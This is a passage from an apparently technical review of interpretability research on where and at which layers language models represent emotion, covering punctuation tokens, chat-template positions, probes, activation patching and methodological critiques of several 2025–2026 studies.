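*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) later supported the general idea that minor tokens matter, finding that articles, commas and similar tokens carry a surprising amount of context. Removing them lowered scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over longer texts. But deleting a comma also makes a text less natural, so a lower score does not prove that the comma's vector stored anything.

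Replacing a vector while leaving the text intact is a cleaner test. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles, then ran this test on all three. In a typical puzzle, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the question is whether Harry is round.

The researchers set chosen vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if zeroing its vectors made accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the other vectors. Full stops and question marks together were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

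Even the GPT-2 result partly depends on the format of the puzzles. The example puzzle ends with a question mark. If the model predicts its answer from that token, the last layers will need it whether or not punctuation normally gathers information. The full stops are a better comparison with the commas that Tigges and colleagues studied. In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

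Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector at a single full stop, after "Dave is nice", with the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. At layer 4, DeepSeek's answers matched the transplanted fact about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at the other layers. Gemma's answers hardly changed at any layer. The researchers suggest that Gemma's longer context window, or its training on the outputs of a larger model, might explain the difference.

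None of these puzzles involves emotion, and a model might handle a logical fact differently from a general mood. Still, the results make it risky to assume that every model has tokens that play the role commas play in Pythia 2.8B.

### Which tokens does the model attend to when it names an emotion?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, began with the token where a model has to name an emotion. They tested ten chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their texts came from a collection of 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had reported which of 13 emotions they felt. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" reported feeling proud.

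Each prompt gave two solved examples, then a new description followed by "Answer:". The researchers compared only the model's scores for the 13 emotion words. The models agreed with the writers at least about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for human readers and about 7 percent for guessing. Later analysis used only the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly, which probably favours texts with an obvious emotion.

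Tak and colleagues recorded the three tokens that each attention head in Meta's 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B attended to most from the last token of the prompt. In the early layers, these were mostly parts of the prompt's format, such as "Answer" and the colon. From layer 9 onward, they included words such as "pregnant", "graduated", "promotion" and "spider". These words describe events rather than name emotions, so the model was not just attending to emotion words. In the last few layers, the last token attended mainly to itself.

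Attention alone is weak evidence, because a head can attend strongly to a token and take little information from it. Tak and colleagues therefore also replaced the attention output at the last token with the output from a description of a different emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, this changed the answer to the copied emotion most reliably around layers 9 to 11, where attention had shifted to the emotional words. When they instead asked the model to name the first word of the description, the critical layers were at the end of the model. The middle layers therefore appear to matter for the emotion task rather than for answering questions in general.

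These results show that emotional information passes directly from emotional words to the final token. They give little support to the idea that it first gathers at the end of the description. Tak and colleagues had suspected this and repeated their tests at the last five tokens of the prompt. Probe accuracy rose steadily towards the final token, but the description's last token did not stand out, and only the final token had a clear set of critical layers.

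This does not contradict the findings on commas in Pythia. The descriptions were short and the answer came immediately afterwards, and the full stops mattered least under those conditions in the distance experiment. The five-token window also excludes punctuation earlier in a description. Several of the lists of most-attended tokens include full stops as well as the emotional words, so some information may have come through them.

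The best position for reading emotion also depends on what the model has to do next. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that the last token was not consistently the most informative for sentiment.

The prompts Tak and colleagues used end just before the model must name an emotion, so the vector at the last token has to encode one. That may explain why their result differs from the one in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*.

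### Where emotion directions peak in ordinary text

Both lines of work used tasks with a right answer, but Hollowell's single-token scores for Gemma 2 27B come from ordinary documents totaling 25.1 million tokens.

The directions that peaked on what he called "structurally non-conceptual" tokens numbered 90 out of 171 (52.6 percent):

| Type of token | Directions that peak there |
|---|---|
| Number | 36 |
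| Punctuation mark or symbol | 23 |
| Space or line break | 20 |
| Function word | 11 |

The true share of misleading peaks is probably higher, because he did not judge the other 81. If a peak falls on "pounding", the word might describe a heart or a hammer, and a reader can't tell which from the token alone.

The highest-scoring token also tends not to be the emotion's own name, even in documents that contain it. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion, 3,420 in all, and found the emotion's name in 148 of them. The name was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of those 148 documents, or 6.1 percent.

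This figure is less of a problem than it sounds. The stories used to derive the directions deliberately left out the emotion's name, so the name did not contribute to the directions. The 723 top-scoring documents stored in full also average about 1,150 tokens, so a token picked at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of matching a word that occurs once. The peaks usually fall elsewhere, but they land on the emotion's name far more often than chance would predict.

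The numbers come from one source of documents, a collection of chatbot conversations that replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". The peak falls on the digit. Hollowell gives the example "NAME_1 was overjoyed" and suggests that the peak may be an artefact of the placeholder, or that the model may gather emotional information at names, as Tigges and colleagues found. The digit comes before "overjoyed", so its vector cannot summarise that word. If the high score reflects emotion at all, the emotion must come from earlier text or from a prediction of what follows.

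The 171 peaks are not independent observations either. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family peak on the same digit in the same document. In the fear family, the top 20 passages for each of 16 directions give 320 peaks, but only 72 of them are distinct.

### Summary or side effect?

A high score at a full stop might mean that the model has gathered the emotion of the preceding sentence there, or it might come from something about full stops unrelated to emotion. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several internal features that respond to the ends of sentences as such, including separate ones for full stops and for punctuation around dialogue. An emotion direction that overlaps slightly with such a feature will score high at full stops in any text, even text with no emotional content.

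Hollowell's control supports this second explanation for at least some of the peaks. He ran the same procedure on 200 random directions, and 66.0 percent of their peaks fell on non-conceptual tokens, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion directions. A peak on a comma or a digit may therefore have nothing to do with emotion, though those tokens could still hold emotional information.

A full stop, like a template token, can score high on an emotion direction partly because of a constant offset and partly because it carries information about the sentence before it. Suppose a full stop scores 5 on an anger direction after an angry sentence and 4 after a calm one, while the word "furious" scores 3. The full stop has the highest score in both texts, but only the one-point difference between its own scores is information about the sentence. Comparing the same token across two texts separates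 this information from the offset, which ranking the tokens within one text cannot do.

In the generator message, a researcher could change "My brother was furious about the cold," to "My brother was thrilled about the cold," and leave the comma alone. Any difference between the comma's two vectors must then come from the changed word. The possible results of this swap, and of patching the comma afterwards, are as follows:

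| Test | If the comma gathers emotion that the model uses | If its high score is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change "furious" to "thrilled" and score the comma again | The anger score falls | The anger score stays about the same |
| Copy the comma's vector from the "thrilled" version into the "furious" version | Later predictions about the brother become more positive | Later predictions barely change |

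A change in the first test alone would show only that some trace of the word reached the comma. Many later tokens will contain such a trace, so the researcher should also score neutral words nearby, such as "the" in "the cold". If the comma changes no more than these words do, there is little reason to call it a summary. The second test shows whether the model uses what is stored at the comma. The commas in Pythia 2.8B passed this test for sentiment. Hollowell's evidence is only observational, so it is still unknown whether Gemma uses what is stored there for the 171 emotion directions.

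The same swaps can help show whose emotion a token encodes. In the party stories, the second mention of John's name encoded his preference, since it came after the description of his feelings. The generator message mentions the brother only once, before "furious", so the vector at "brother" cannot encode his anger. If the message continued with "He's asleep now", the vector at "He" could encode it. Changing "furious" to "thrilled" and comparing the effect at "He" with the effect at a later "I" would show whether the model links the anger to the brother or to everyone in the house.

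## How does the emotional content change from early to late layers?

The vector at each token starts with only the word's usual associations, and later layers can add meaning from all the text up to that point. Studies disagree about which layers hold emotion, largely because some measure the emotion a text conveys and others measure how ready the model is to output a word for it.

At "basement" in the generator message, the model has enough context to detect the danger, but the first attention step can bring in only the embeddings of earlier words, such as "generator" and "running". Recognising the danger requires combining those words, which may take several layers. A full account of the message would therefore give an emotion score for each token at each layer.

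Raw scores from different layers of such a grid are not comparable, because vectors tend to get longer with depth. In Hollowell's measurements of Gemma 2 27B, their average length was about 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31. A vector that pointed towards fear to the same degree at both layers would score about six times as high at the later one. Researchers have to divide by the length or compare two texts at the same layer.

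### When does the arrangement of emotions settle?

Hollowell computed his 171 emotion directions at each of the model's 46 layers. He averaged over the tokens of each story, so his measurements show how the directions differ between layers but not between token positions. At each layer he measured the cosine similarity between every pair of directions, then compared these similarities with those at layer 31, the layer he used for his main results. He repeated the procedure on the tokens' fixed embeddings, before any layer had run.

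| Layers | Similarity of the arrangement to layer 31 | Correlation of first axis with valence | Correlation of second axis with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.882 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The figures are averages over each range of layers, and the arousal figures before layer 27 leave out the sign of the correlation, which kept changing.

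Much of the final arrangement is already present in the embeddings. The directions for "afraid" and "scared", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.960 there and 0.987 at layer 31. An average of embeddings does not depend on word order, so this part of the arrangement comes only from which words the stories contain.

The arrangement of the emotion directions then hardly changes for about twenty layers, though those layers could still be processing context. Each direction is an average over many stories, so a layer could greatly change how the model represents individual sentences without moving the averages relative to one another. For example, if a few frightened characters say they are "not calm", a layer that handles the negation correctly will barely shift the average for fear.

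The arrangement changes quickly between layers 22 and 26, where most of the rise in the valence correlation happens. The directions also become easier to read as words in these layers. Hollowell converted each direction into scores for all 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and looked up the rank of the emotion's own name. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. Common emotion words did not become readable earlier than rare ones, so word frequency does not explain the jump. He did not test whether directions unrelated to emotion become readable at the same depth. If they do, the jump is a general feature of the model's later layers.

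Other models may not have such a sharp transition. Hollowell judged from the published figures that the arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes smoothly from the earliest layers onward. He also noted that van der Ben and colleagues found a transition halfway through Apertus-8B but no sharp one in Gemma-4-E4B.

### Do the layers build arousal from nothing?

Arousal rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute it. The rise is real, but part of it comes from how he measured arousal, because each figure refers only to the second axis and information about arousal can be spread over several axes.

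Just before arousal settled on the second axis, it was split between the second and third. At layer 26, the second axis alone had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings (ignoring the sign), but the two axes together reached 0.71. By layer 31, the second axis alone had risen to 0.67, while the two together had risen only to 0.75. Most of the second axis's improvement therefore seems to be a rotation of information the model already had.

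The embedding figure of 0.18 also covers only the second axis, so arousal may still be encoded elsewhere in the embeddings. Earlier studies of fixed word vectors, which Hollowell cites, recovered human emotion ratings from the vectors but found only valence among the main axes. It is safer to conclude that valence is prominent from the beginning, while arousal becomes prominent only after layer 26.

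### Why do studies disagree about depth?

Tak and colleagues located emotion in the middle layers, while *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* located it in the early ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the difference came from the prompts and datasets. They trained a probe at each layer of five chat models to identify one of six emotions from the last token of the prompt. They gave the models the same texts with no instruction, with an instruction to identify the emotion, and with that instruction plus solved examples.

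Their results for tweets in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31, show how much the instruction matters:

| Prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet with no instruction | 57% | 53% | 52% | 54% |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 57% | 66% | 81% | 79% |
| Longer version of the same instruction | 56% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Instruction and solved examples | 56% | 69% | 78% | 75% |

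With no instruction, accuracy peaked in the early layers and then slipped. With the short instruction, it kept rising until layer 25. Results from the same model and tweets could therefore place emotion in either the early or the late layers, depending on the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that when the next token has to name an emotion, keeping and strengthening the emotional information in later layers helps the model predict that token. Otherwise, the later layers can replace it with whatever information the next token requires.

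Their explanation does not account for the third row. The longer instruction also asks for the emotion, yet it lost nearly all of the benefit. They included it to check whether the solved examples helped only by making the prompt longer. The result shows that length was not the reason, but also that asking for the emotion is not enough by itself. The wording may affect how directly the last token leads into the answer, although the experiment did not test this.

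Emotion also appears to emerge in earlier layers when the text in a dataset expresses it clearly. With no instruction, a probe reached 89 percent by layer 3 on stories that a language model had written to evoke particular emotions, compared with 57 percent on tweets.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that later layers represent emotion in a similar way across datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took emotion directions from the machine-written stories and used them to decide which of two descriptions written by real people expressed a given emotion. Accuracy was between 86 and 97 percent for the six emotions, about the same as with directions taken from the descriptions themselves. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each emotion, which was always between layers 19 and 31. In the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, directions for the same emotion from different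 datasets had little in common and were sometimes opposite.

This is good evidence that the late directions are not specific to one dataset. But every text in the comparison came with a prompt to infer the emotion, so the shared directions might represent either the emotion itself or the model's preparation to name it.

### Is a late emotion feature an emotion or a label?

In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) examined what the vectors contain at each depth, not only whether a probe succeeds. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature comes with a short description, such as "concepts related to fear and anxiety". They ran 9,870 texts through two Gemma models and one Llama model, kept the most active features for each emotion, and grouped the descriptions by topic.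 Another language model then sorted the topics into syntax, general concepts and emotion.

In all three models, syntax features appeared first, then concepts, then emotions. Shu and colleagues argue that probes that succeed in the middle layers are probably detecting concepts that go with an emotion. A feature for funerals, for example, would help a probe predict sadness, but their method would count it as a concept.

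A probe that finds emotion in the middle layers and an autoencoder that finds it only later may both be right, because the two methods use different criteria for emotion. Concepts and emotions are also hard to separate, and here the distinction depends on brief feature descriptions and a language model's judgment of them. "Late" can also include layers well before the last few. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, one of the features that affected the answers was at layer 15, and its description mentions emotional expressions and relationships.

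The bigger problem is that Shu and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of prompts ending in "the emotion implied is:", just before the model had to produce an emotion word. A late-layer feature at that token could represent the emotion in the text, or it could mainly make a word like "anger" more likely to come next. A feature can do one without the other. For disgust, they found no dedicated feature among those that influenced the answer, and the model seemed to reach the label through features for negative sentiment and emotional turmoil.

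A researcher can separate the emotion a text conveys from the model's readiness to name it by placing the instruction after the text. Because attention is causal, the vectors at the text's tokens are the same at every layer with or without the instruction. The model must therefore extract any emotional information in those vectors without being asked, and the instruction can affect only later tokens. The grid would show whether the late-layer features are already present at the end of the text or only at the final colon.

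In Keeman's study, which used scenes without emotion words, probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers (by layer 4 or 5 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B). Accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed peaked later. Each emotion appeared in three different settings, with grief following a death, a ruined career or a breakup, so a probe could not identify it from the general topic alone. However, Keeman also measured at a token just before an emotion label, so the model's preparation to output that label may have influenced the later peak.

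Smaller models also appeared to rely on more of their layers for these scenes. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, Keeman removed the output of one attention layer at a time and counted the layers whose removal cut accuracy by more than 20 percent. Of the 16 layers, one met this threshold for texts with emotion words and 12 did for scenes without them. In the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, at most one layer did in either case, so the contrast may not hold in larger models.

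The layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor basis for comparison when accuracy is near its maximum across layers. On texts with emotion words, Keeman's best probe was at the last layer in the chat version of Llama 3 8B and just past the middle in the base version. Both probes had essentially perfect scores, so the difference in layer means very little.

Where emotional information appears to peak also depends on whether a study measures the residual stream or what a layer adds to it. In Keeman's tests, this information peaked 43 to 75 percent of the way through the model in the attention layers' output, and as late as 97 percent in the MLP layers' output. Keeman suggests that the middle-layer result from Tak and colleagues may largely reflect attention. If attention adds the emotional information midway and later layers preserve it, the information will peak midway in the attention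 output but plateau from there on in the residual stream.

### Negation

None of these comparisons fully separates the emotional words in a text from its meaning. Negation can, because "I am not happy" contains a happy word but describes an unhappy person. But the word "not" may itself affect an emotion score. When Hollowell looked at the passages that scored highest for "desperate" and "surprised", most had no relevant emotional content, and the peaks often fell on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't".

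A better test keeps the words the same and changes only their order:

| Sentence | Writer's emotion | Last emotion word |
|---|---|---|
| I am not sad, I am happy. | happy | happy |
| I am happy, I am not sad. | happy | sad |
| I am not happy, I am sad. | sad | sad |
| I am sad, I am not happy. | sad | happy |

All four sentences contain the same tokens, so their average embeddings are identical. If the vector at the full stop mainly reflects the most recent emotion word, the first and fourth sentences will score as the happiest. If it reflects the meaning of the sentence, the first and second will score highest. Repeating the comparison at each layer would show whether the model moves from one pattern to the other, and at what depth.

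The negation test by Tigges and colleagues measured this kind of change only at the negated word, whose score usually flipped between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. In "Don't doubt it", the score at "doubt" should go from negative to positive. "Don't" could not cause that change just by making everything near it more negative, so a flip in this direction is evidence that the model combines the two words. However, the test used few examples, and it compared only two layers, so it can't show how gradual the change was.

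No number of layers can correct the score at "Happy" in "Happy is the last thing I am", because the reversal comes later.

### A neutral sentence after good or bad news

Suppose one message begins "My cancer test came back positive" and another begins "My cancer test came back negative", and both continue with "I'm putting the kettle on." Any difference between the two vectors at "kettle" must come from the earlier text.

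"Positive" is usually a pleasant word, but here it means that the writer probably has cancer. If the message with "positive" has the more pleasant score at "kettle", the model has carried forward the word's connotation; if it has the less pleasant score, the model has carried forward the meaning of the news. The result could differ between layers, with earlier layers carrying the connotation and later layers carrying the meaning.

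*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared good and bad news directly, but did not follow the news with a neutral sentence. Each set of prompts had three versions, such as being accepted into a "dream PhD program", being rejected from it, and receiving an email about it. The score was the average next-token log probability of words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", minus the average for words such as "noted", "okay" and "sorry". In three small chat models, good news both raised the score relative to the neutral version and bad news lowered it in 69, 80 and 85 percent of sets. If the two signs were independent coin tosses, this combination would occur 25 percent of the time, not the 50 percent that Venkatesh treats as chance, so the evidence that the models distinguish the news from its topic is stronger than the paper claims.

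Venkatesh then patched vectors from the news versions into the neutral version, one layer at a time. The effect of bad news peaked 14 to 27 percent of the way through the models, and the effect of good news at 53 to 66 percent. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" trigger a quick, shallow response, while a warm reply requires the model to work out what the good outcome means.

This difference in depth may not be real. "Accepted" is as recognisable a word as "rejected", so it is unclear why only one of them would have an effect in early layers. The score also measures how the reply is likely to begin, and most of its supposedly negative words are just flat in tone. It may therefore reflect when the model prepares to congratulate someone more than when it represents the news as good.

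How Venkatesh calculated the peaks could matter even more. Patching in bad news lowers the score, so a search for the largest signed change would select the layer where bad news had the least effect. A search for the largest change in either direction would avoid this problem, but the paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect", which could mean either. Until someone repeats the analysis and specifies how it treats the sign, the result is weak evidence that models process bad news earlier.

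Keeman reports that Zhang and Zhong (2025) found emotional information persists for hundreds of tokens after it is introduced. This persistence alone does not show whether a later token carries the connotation of the word "positive" or the information that the writer may be ill.

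## Do the positions just before the reply hold the user's tone or the reply's?

The token just before the reply holds the user's tone and probably some of the reply's, but the evidence for the user's tone is much stronger. In seven open chat models, a probe at that token identified the emotion of the user's message 72 to 81 percent of the time. The evidence for the reply's tone comes mainly from an experiment in which researchers kept the user's message the same and asked for replies with different emotions. The vectors at the last input token differed, but they may have reflected the request rather than the coming reply.

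### Why the two tones have to differ

The natural test is to score one emotion direction at both the end of the user's message and the pre-reply token in each prompt. The model then writes its reply, and someone who hasn't seen the scores rates the reply's tone. If the pre-reply token holds the reply's tone, its scores should correlate more strongly with the ratings than the end-of-message scores do.

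When a model samples its words, the same prompt can produce replies with different tones, even though the vector at the pre-reply token is the same each time. The rating of reply tone for each prompt should therefore be an average over several replies.

The test works only if the prompts separate the user's tone from the reply's. Suppose a researcher rates both on a scale where negative numbers are unpleasant, and uses these four messages:

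| Message | User's tone | Reply's tone |
|---|---|---|
| My partner has just left me, please write me a silly limerick | −2 | 1 |
| I'm a bit low, the cat has a cold | −1 | −1 |
| The generator is in the basement and we're all cosy | 1 | −1 |
| I got the job! | 2 | 1 |

Both columns average zero, and their products add up to zero as well:

$$(-2)(1) + (-1)(-1) + (1)(-1) + (2)(1) = 0$$

The two tones are therefore uncorrelated. If a position's scores exactly follow the user's tone, they will have a correlation of 0 with the reply's tone, whereas scores that exactly follow the reply's tone will have a correlation of 1. If every reply instead matched its message's tone, with both columns reading −2, −1, 1, 2, the correlation would be 1 in both cases and could not be used to distinguish them.

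A position may also hold both tones. Adding the two columns gives (−1, −2, 0, 3), which correlates 0.85 with the user's tone and 0.53 with the reply's. A constant offset, like the one that template tokens tend to have, changes neither correlation.

In real conversations the two tones are usually correlated. If a position's scores contain only the user's tone and unrelated noise, then

$$r(\text{score}, \text{reply}) = r(\text{score}, \text{user}) \times r(\text{user}, \text{reply})$$

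If the two values on the right-hand side are 0.7 and 0.6, the scores will correlate 0.42 with the reply, even though the position contains no information about the reply beyond what follows from the user's tone. A correlation with the reply is evidence of additional information only if it exceeds this product.

The labelling task that Tak and colleagues used is an extreme case because the correct reply is the name of the writer's emotion. The rise in probe accuracy towards the last token could therefore reflect either the emotion in the text or the answer the model was about to give.

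### Reading the user's emotion from the last token

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, looked for the user's emotion at this position on a large scale. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They started with 300,000 Reddit comments, which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, sorted into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Many were neutral, so Qwen3-32B also rewrote some of the neutral comments to express an assigned emotion and wrote about 60,000 new posts. The rewritten and new texts make up about 40 percent of the roughly 400,000 texts in the final collection.

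The labels also came from Qwen3-32B, and at least one is plainly wrong. The paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

The probe was a small neural network with two layers, which received the vector at the last token of the input. Zhang and Zhong trained it on the base version of each model, on the chat version with the bare message as input, and on the chat version with the message inside its chat template. The test set had equal numbers of each emotion, so guessing would score about 14 percent. At the final layer, the accuracies were as follows:

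| Model | Base version | Chat version, bare message | Chat version, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

The template helped in all seven chat models, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the markers for the assistant's turn and its reasoning help organise the final vector, but they did not test this.

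One alternative explanation is that the template just makes the last token the same in every prompt. In a bare message, the last token is whatever the user typed last, perhaps "lol" or "basement". Much of its vector represents that token and what might follow it, which the probe has to learn to ignore.

Another is that bare text is unfamiliar to a chat model, which saw templates throughout its chat training. The Llama results fit this explanation. On bare messages, the chat versions scored 1.8 to 4.1 points below their base versions, and the template brought them slightly above. (The paper concludes that chat training sharpens emotional representations, but on bare messages this is true only of the Qwen models.)

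The gain could also come from the reply. At the end of the template the model is preparing to answer, and replies to sad messages start differently from replies to angry ones. To test this, a researcher could keep the opening of the template but replace the turn boundary with a fixed string that doesn't call for a reply, such as a row of dashes. If the probe did just as well at the last dash, the reply would have little to do with the gain.

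Probes can detect the user's emotion at the last token in early layers. A quarter of the way through the model, their accuracy was already 64 percent in Qwen3 4B and 74 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen3 4B, accuracy peaked at 80 percent three quarters of the way through and was still 79 percent at the final layer, where the vector determines the first token of the reply. The user's emotion therefore remains readable in that model's last layers, and the reply's emotion does not seem to replace it.

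Zhang and Zhong also probed the embeddings and found accuracy at chance, the only possible result at a template token.

### Could the probe be reading the reply instead?

Replies don't always match the user's emotion. If they did, these probes might be detecting the reply's tone. Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer the test messages, then used Qwen3-32B to label the emotion of each answer. Only 18 percent of angry messages to Qwen3 4B and 16 percent of those to Llama 3.2 3B got an angry reply. For disgust, the figures were 14 and 8 percent.

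This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trained probe can learn any consistent link between the user's tone and the reply's. Suppose a model always responds to anger with an apology and to sadness with comfort. The reply's tone would differ from the user's but still reveal the user's emotion, so a probe could identify anger by detecting a coming apology. Ruling this out requires cases where the same user emotion leads to different replies.

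Zhang and Zhong produced replies whose tone differed from the user's, though for another purpose. They repeated their experiment with the instruction "You are very emotional." before the user's message. In Qwen3 4B, the share of sad messages that got a sad reply rose from 56 to 95 percent. But the share of sad replies that answered a sad message fell from 50 to 15 percent, so most sad replies now went to users who weren't sad. The messages were the same in both conditions, so the instruction changed the tone of the replies without naming a specific emotion.

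They trained their probes to identify the user's emotion, not the reply's. A probe trained on the replies' labels, using the same messages with and without the instruction, would be a much better test of whether the token just before the reply holds the reply's tone.

### The same message with six different replies

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) kept the user's message fixed and varied the emotion of the reply. The model received each message six times, each time with a prompt meant to elicit a different emotion. A judge model, whose labels the researchers checked by hand, labeled about 99 percent of the replies as expressing the intended emotion.

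The last input token was identical in all six versions, so its vectors coincided at first. In layer-by-layer plots, separate clusters for the six emotions began to appear at layer 9. The user's message was the same each time, so it cannot be the source of the clusters, and the last token must carry information about something other than the user's tone.

That information might be the tone of the coming reply, or just the emotion the prompt asked for. These are as hard to separate as matching tones in the four-message example, because 99 percent of the replies expressed the requested emotion. The failures, where the reply expressed a different emotion, could in principle separate them, but there are very few and they may be unusual in other ways.

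An instruction that changes the tone indirectly, like "You are very emotional", or a situation that calls for a particular tone without anyone asking for it, would avoid part of the problem. For example, a good reply to the generator message sounds alarmed, although the message doesn't give an instruction about tone or name an alarming emotion.

### Readings at the start of the assistant's message

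Most emotion directions come from stories about characters, but Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built theirs from chat replies. They used four pairs of opposing moods: sad and happy, bored and interested, distracted and focused, and impulsive and planning. For each pair, they told each model to answer 20 to 24 neutral questions in each mood, then took the difference between the average vectors of the two sets of replies, scaled so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate. Because these directions describe how the assistant sounds, they are a natural choice for detecting the reply's tone.

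Martorell and Bianchi used eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns, with another model playing the user. They read the directions at the pre-reply token, from which the model predicts the first token of its message, among other places.

The directions do detect the tone of a finished reply. Martorell and Bianchi had the models answer again with an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", then removed the instruction and scored the new replies. In all eight models, replies written to sound happy scored higher than replies written to sound sad, and the other three pairs of moods showed the same pattern. But these scores come from finished replies, so they don't show that the directions also detect the tone at the pre-reply token.

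Another of their experiments shows how strongly the readings at the pre-reply token depend on the latest message. At each turn, they replaced the user's next message with a question that asked the model to rate its own happiness, or another of the four states, from 0 to 9. Although the two versions of the conversation were identical up to that message, their scores at the pre-reply token had a median correlation of only 0.12. When the replacement question was about the length of the previous reply, the correlation was similar, at 0.15. For comparison, the scores before two consecutive replies in the unaltered conversation correlated at 0.50.

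If the pre-reply token mainly stored the mood of the conversation so far, a question about length would not have made so much difference. The result fits the idea that the position reflects the reply the model is about to give, since a single digit has hardly any emotional tone, but it also fits the idea that it reflects the user's latest message, which changed too. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the user's real message and adding a short request at the end, such as "Answer with one digit".

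All these measurements come from models rounded to 4 bits. Jeong found that even rounding to 8 bits could greatly change which emotions a model represents as similar, so the correlations might differ in the unrounded models.

### Preference along the turn boundary

Gilg and colleagues directly compared several positions at the turn boundary, but probed for preference rather than emotion. The two are related because a preference also ranks things as better or worse. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and converted the choices into a utility score for each task. They fitted a probe to these scores on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose its settings, and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

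| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

In both models, the probe did better than one fitted to the output of a separate text encoder, which turns a text into a single vector. The probe therefore used information beyond what the encoder could extract from the content of the task.

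The paper compares separate probes fitted at the end-of-turn marker, the token that names the assistant's role, and the last token before the reply. In Gemma, the three results were within 0.01 of each other. In Qwen, the two later positions did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker. The paper is inconsistent about which position produced the Qwen figure of 0.943. The main text gives the end-of-turn marker for both models, but an appendix gives the last token before the reply for Qwen.

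They also tried averaging over the tokens of the task itself. This was visibly worse in Gemma, although the paper shows the gap only in a plot. They did not try it in Qwen. An average does not represent the end of the user's message well, because it includes early tokens whose vectors cannot reflect the whole task. The last word or punctuation mark of the task would be a fairer comparison.

In Gemma, information about preference is already present at the end-of-turn marker, several tokens before the reply begins. If emotion behaves the same way, comparing template tokens with each other will show little, and it would be more useful to compare the template with the user's own words. But each position had its own probe, so equal accuracy does not show that the positions hold the same information. One probe could succeed by detecting features of the task and another by detecting how willingly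 the model will answer.

Some of their other results suggest that the end of the user's turn reflects the character the model is about to play as well as the user's words. They gave Gemma true and false statements and applied the preference probe at the end-of-turn marker. By default, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt also told the model to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations higher than true ones. The statements were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the character.

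The same probe can also give different results before and after a reply. By default, Gemma's vectors scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. With a prompt that described an evil character, this gap shrank at the end of the user's turn. When the researchers supplied a reply that carried out the task, the gap reversed at the end of that reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both positions but did not reverse. A reading taken after the reply is therefore a poor guide to what the model represented before it.

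### Whose emotion is it?

Even if a probe clearly detected sadness at the token just before the reply, that would not show whether the sadness was the user's, the assistant's or someone else's. Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's own. If someone writes "My brother was furious about the cold, but we're all cosy now", such a probe could respond to either the brother's anger or the writer's contentment.

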